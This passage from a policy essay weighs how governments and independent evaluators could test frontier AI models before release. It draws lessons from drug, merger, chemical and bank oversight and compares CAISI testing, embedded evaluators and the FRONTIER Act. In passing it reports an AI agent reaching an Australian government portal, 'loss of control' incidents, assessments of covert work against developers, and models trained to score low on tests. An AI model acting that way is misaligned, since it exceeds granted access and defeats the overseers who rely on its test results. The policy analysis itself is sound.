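A law that forces labs to report to the government raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American courts generally let a state make a business disclose plain facts about its product if the facts are uncontroversial and the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. If the state demands an opinion, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and few laws pass.

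*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fail in court. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

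A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had ruled against another Californian law, which required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The state argued that the reports would not be public, but the judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the information. A safety report therefore isn't automatically exempt because it is confidential.

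A lab could cite both cases against a duty to assess catastrophic risk, because deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement, unlike reporting the number of successful attacks in a standard test. California could reply that the laws in those cases concerned what people may lawfully say and read online, whereas its frontier AI law, SB 53, concerns a product that might help someone build a weapon. That seems a good answer for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it would be weaker if a legislature asked labs to report on how their models discuss politics.

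Requiring a lab to let officials test a model would expose more of its secrets than requiring it to write a report on the model's risks, but it could be easier to defend under the First Amendment because the lab wouldn't have to state anything. The lab would be more likely to object that the test was an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a police demand for their guest records. Congress could give labs a similar chance to challenge a test.

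### Documented and feared abuses

| Worry | Public evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punish a lab for criticising them | Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic | Documented by one court; another rejected the claim about a parallel measure |
| Officials silence the testers | Reported orders to CAISI in June; no published research by November | Reported; motive unclear |
| The agency that judges models also wants them | Reports that the NSA deployed Mythos | Reported; no sign that it got the model through a safety review |
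| Officials review one lab more harshly than another | Reported differences over Mythos and GPT-5.5 | Suspected; an innocent explanation is available |
| Officials choose trusted partners for political reasons | None, and the administration has not published the list | Feared |
| Officials use a lab's test results against it in an unrelated dispute | None | Feared |

There is no public case of officials misusing something they learned from a pre-release test. Such misuse could have gone unreported, because a lab might keep quiet to protect its next release. But officials did not need early access to punish Anthropic, which is evidence against the claim that early access is what makes them dangerous.

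### What defenders of government access reply

Some secrecy is necessary. If labs knew the questions in the NSA's test, they could train their models to score low on them, and a detailed list of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals. These risks justify classifying the tests. But the government didn't classify the framework, and the risks don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who can extend it or how a lab can appeal.

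Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to judge dangers to the public. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job. Even Amodei agreed, in his statement of 26 February, that the Pentagon and not private companies makes military decisions, though he disagreed about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for certain purposes. But voters can hold officials to account only for decisions they hear about, so the more a government relies on its democratic mandate, the harder it is to justify hiding its rules from voters.

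The most practical argument for government access is that, without it, the developer is often the only one checking an unreleased model. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had got into an Australian government portal, and a company that finds a danger has commercial reasons to play it down. Private auditors can help, but the lab usually hires them. This is a good argument for letting officials examine the model, but it doesn't justify letting the same officials write the test, grade it, use the model and decide what anyone else may know. Proposals for independent assessors try to separate those jobs.

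## Which rules keep the safety benefit and limit the cost?

A good rule would require labs to tell officials about a model early, let testers examine it without taking a copy, and keep those testers separate from the officials who buy models or punish labs. Each of these choices has drawbacks. Four older American schemes that also let officials see private projects early give some idea of how large the benefits and drawbacks can be.

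### Drugs, mergers, chemicals and banks

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send its plan and laboratory results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. The trial can then begin unless the FDA objects. The agency normally won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA had put about 9 per cent of roughly 1,400 applications from 2013 on hold, so most companies lost no more than the 30 days.

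The FDA reviews a plan to give a new drug to a small group of volunteers, and further trials usually follow before anyone can sell it. An AI lab can go from a review to millions of users in a day. An unreleased model may also already be writing its developer's code, whereas an untested drug has no effect in storage. And drug companies usually hold patents, so a leak harms them less than it would harm a lab that relies on secrecy.

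Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, which they did for 37 of about 1,800 deals in the year to September 2023. The filings are exempt from public-records requests. Wollmann (2019) studied a 2001 change that raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became much more common among them. Companies had apparently been avoiding some mergers because officials would hear about them in time.

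A duty to report AI projects might deter recklessness in the same way. However, the deterrent in merger review probably depends on officials' power to go to court to stop a deal. Officials can also judge a merger from documents, without testing anything. And a court can break up a merged company later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and may mark parts of the notice as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of notices claimed some information was confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 of these claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. The agency may have chosen the weakest claims to challenge, but with so few challenges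 companies had little reason to mark less as confidential. The EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals it had reviewed.

Congress changed the law in 2016 so that production of a new chemical can't begin until the EPA has reached a decision. In 2023, the GAO found that the agency was finishing fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. AI reviews could also run late, and they would go out of date faster because a lab may change a model's training, tools or safeguards every few weeks, while a chemical stays the same after its review.

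Bank supervision has no waiting period because it is continuous. Examiners work inside the largest banks all year, and neither they nor the bank may normally publish the examiners' findings. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention because of their size ranking within a supervisory district. The banks that received more attention had safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

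Confidential supervision can fail, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough, and the secrecy rule kept the findings from its customers.

Bank examiners also have decades of experience in measuring capital and bad loans, while AI testers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape its controls. The case for keeping findings secret indefinitely is weaker for AI, because a lab can usually survive a bad test result, whereas a leaked bank finding can start a run that ruins a healthy bank within days.

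### What triggers a report, and how much it reveals

A threshold in computing power gives early warning, but it measures a project's size rather than its danger. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the usual American threshold. A capability threshold would still cover it, but someone has to test the model to know whether the rule applies. A sensible compromise is to let computing power trigger a short notice, and let a high score or a risky new use, such as giving an agent internet access for long periods, trigger testing.

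The more a lab discloses, the less likely testers are to miss something, but the more there is to leak. The U.S. Senate text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is near the high end of disclosure. It would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a system's training and architecture, which is more than most safety tests need. It would also fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying.

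A narrower rule would first require labs to provide test results, a description of the safeguards and access to a version of the model without them. Testers could ask for more if they gave a written reason. But testers don't always know what is missing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. The chemical audits suggest also requiring labs to justify each confidentiality claim and officials to check a sample of those claims.

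### Who looks, and where

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If 20 state governments received a full report and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. Sending the states a summary and keeping the full report in one place would avoid most of that risk, but state investigators would then depend on someone else's summary.

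Labs have more reason to be open with testers who neither buy models nor enforce the law. But testers with no link to an enforcer may find a serious danger and be unable to do anything about it. Requiring testers to report only urgent findings to an enforcer, and to keep everything else confidential, addresses this problem and preserves most of the openness.

Testing on the lab's servers protects the weights but not a classified test's questions. In principle, both could go inside sealed hardware whose contents neither side can read. Chip makers sell hardware designed for this, known as confidential computing, but researchers with physical access have broken several versions of it. A lab couldn't yet rely on it to protect its weights from an intelligence agency that housed the machine.

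### How long a review lasts, and what follows it

The most important part of a review deadline is what happens when officials miss it. Suppose five labs each release a covered model every two months, and each model needs a 30-day review. If each team reviews one model at a time, the 30 reviews a year would take about two and a half teams on average. But labs often launch in response to each other, and four models may arrive in the same week. With three teams, the fourth model either goes out unreviewed or waits another month.

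Letting the lab go ahead when a review misses its deadline protects it from slow officials, but it also lets a government weaken the rule by underfunding the testers. Making the lab wait avoids that problem but exposes the lab to official delays, as the chemical reviews showed. Allowing officials one extension, with published reasons, would be a reasonable compromise. The review period should start only when testers have working access, or a lab could use up the time by setting up their accounts slowly.

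Officials who can forbid a release can prevent more harm than those who can only advise, but their mistakes also do more harm. Suppose one of those 30 models is too dangerous to release. If the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones, it would flag an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 2.9 safe ones a year. Because more than three-quarters of the flagged models would be safe, banning every flagged model immediately would be very damaging. A short pause for a second team to repeat the test would be much easier to defend.

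Publishing test results lets outsiders check both the lab and the officials, though it can help attackers. On the day of release, a government could publish that it tested the model, how long the test lasted, what access testers had and what they concluded. Anyone can measure the model's abilities by then, so rivals learn little from the results. The government could withhold details of flaws until they are fixed. If testing is voluntary, a lab that expects a bad result might decline the test to avoid even this limited disclosure.

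### Compulsory testing by CAISI

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and computers to do it. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. A law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and a developer could launch without penalty if CAISI missed it.

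These terms fit several of the lessons above. The government gets compulsory access, but a false alarm doesn't stop a launch, and publication puts some pressure on a developer that ignores good advice. OpenAI also wants developers to remain free to share models with other testers before or during CAISI's review. That would help prevent a repeat of the dispute over UK AISI's access and let separate teams work at the same time instead of adding to the delay.

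The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* identifies the requirement's main weakness as its dependence on CAISI's capacity. The institute also warns that Congress could override state laws at once, but building the federal tests and training the assessors would take years, so for a while neither the state nor the federal rules might work.

CAISI's independence is also a problem because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter suspending Fable 5. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report directly to that secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. This would give the testers more influence but put them closer to someone who can punish a lab. A fixed term for the director and a rule against using test results in unrelated disputes would reduce the risk.

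Another option, which OpenAI suggests, is for federal agencies to keep any frontier system off government computers until it has gone through a recognised safety evaluation. Developers wouldn't need a licence and could still sell unevaluated models to everyone else. The rule would matter a lot to a lab with large government contracts but very little to one that gives its model away.

OpenAI went further in a later policy statement, calling for shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop and arguing that meeting them should take priority over faster progress. A test just before release couldn't enforce a slowdown or stop, because the lab would already have finished developing the model.

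### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the voluntary executive order but changing who checks the NSA's work. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

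Using the centres would put technical experts who didn't set the standard between the developer and the NSA, and they could catch errors such as a badly built test. The centres would be independent of the labs but not fully independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors them, buys frontier models as the government's largest customer for military AI, and has fought Anthropic in court. A civilian sponsor, or a right to send a dissenting assessment to Congress, would help.

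The federation's other, simpler proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, the criteria might admit any company that maintains software used by a certain number of hospitals. Companies could then see whether they qualified, and officials would find it harder to reward friends secretly. Criminals might learn which organisations to target for early access, but many are already obvious targets.

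### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Both described giving evaluators access like an employee's. Of the current proposals, this one is closest to the continuous supervision of banks.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, lists minimum conditions for their work, including that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

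OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
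- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than a tester gets by sending a model questions. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

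thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is arguably the main reason to have someone inside. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat. Their dismissals were ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, so current staff may be cautious about what they tell an assessor.

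Reuters reports two precautions under discussion to stop evaluators from carrying secrets between labs: having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second seems much better because employees are less likely to describe a safety failure in front of a colleague sent to observe, while the only drawback of a ban on simultaneous work is some lost evaluator time.

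The right to publish has been the hardest point. According to Reuters' sources, both labs were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones, which could include Faculty, its first embedded evaluator. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

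Even evaluators with formal rights may soften their criticism if they need the lab's permission to return. METR and Redwood said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, their report on the Hugging Face break-in omitted nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring labs from inviting evaluators in future had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure.

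It would also make the findings more useful to governments. The agreements are between the labs and their assessors, so they give officials no general right to see the evidence. Labs might also resist sharing it for legal reasons. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and anything an assessor writes down could become evidence in a similar case.

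### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would not make labs submit models for government testing. It would also make CAISI permanent, give it up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay experts more than the normal government scale.

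Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the auditors would report every six months and see unredacted material, subject to reasonable security measures. CAISI could order an extra audit after an incident or a large change to a model. The audits would give the government regular information about internal practices without giving it the model. However, the company would choose its auditor from the licensed firms and pay it. An auditor could attract clients by being lenient, though it would risk losing its licence. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one reason to be careful.

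The draft was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. The main safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which differs from the draft in several ways.

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer needs an annual audit if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over that period need continuous assessment. This spares small companies, but a lab with $4 billion in revenue could have the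 most dangerous model in the country and still avoid continuous assessment.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials may raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. Yet they are supposed to account for better training methods, which are the main reason a threshold might need to fall. The bill defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, including any loss of control or theft of weights, even if no one is hurt. That definition would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

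The bill is also much more detailed than the draft about what happens after a bad finding. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the orders the secretary could then issue. A provisional order to restrict the model would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the order and, if the developer asked, justify it at a hearing. Anthropic received none of these protections when it lost Fable 5.

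The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick justified his letter to Anthropic partly by the risk of foreign military intelligence using the model, so a future secretary could claim to be acting on different grounds. To rule out a repeat, Congress would need to limit export-control letters directly.

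Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. An order to repair one safeguard within 30 days would be a useful middle step between an auditor's advice and a suspension. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked version would override only less strict state laws, which would reduce the risk of losing working state rules before the federal ones are ready.

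### Laws, contracts and unproven techniques

Labs and governments can set many of these rules by contract. A testing agreement can specify where the model stays, who may see the results, how long the test lasts and what the tester may publish. The embedded evaluators already work this way. If labs still took part voluntarily, the federation's proposals would mostly need a change to the executive order and new instructions to the research centres.

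Only a law can make an unwilling lab open its models or records to outsiders. Congress would also have to pass a law to license auditors, give officials a clear power to suspend a model, or stop them from using an older power instead. A contract is quicker to write, but a lab can decline to renew it after an embarrassing report.

Some proposals depend on methods that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, although OpenAI wants assessors to report on both. Groups of agents are especially hard to assess. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from one model to several agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they gave much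 of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. A law could require reports on these subjects now, but it shouldn't make release depend on a score until testers can show what the score predicts.

| Choice | Compulsory CAISI testing (OpenAI) | Research centres and partner criteria (Federation of American Scientists) | Embedded evaluators (OpenAI's agreements) | Great American AI Act draft |
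|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public release of a highly capable model | A model above the NSA's cyber threshold | The lab's agreement | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue |
| What assessors see | The model and its safeguards | Not specified | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Unredacted company records |
| Who gets the findings | CAISI, then the public | Federal agencies | The lab, then the public in part | CAISI, and states that ask |
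| Independence | Independent of labs; shares a department with export enforcers | Independent of labs; the Pentagon is the sponsor | Independent of government; the lab chooses them | Licensed by CAISI; the developer chooses and pays |
| Place | Includes classified computers | Secure research centres | Inside the lab | Not specified |
| Length | A deadline set by law | Not specified; the order allows up to 30 days of access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | A report every six months |
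| After a bad finding | Advice; the developer decides | No new power to block | The lab decides | Fines or court orders for breaking the rules; the FRONTIER Act adds temporary suspensions |
| What is public | Findings and the developer's response | Criteria for trusted partners | Reports, with redactions | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
| What it needs | A law, and more staff for CAISI | Executive action and contracts | A contract | A law |
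| Least proven part | Measuring self-improvement | Classified tests that outsiders can't check | Detecting covert misbehaviour | Judging whether risk is acceptably low |
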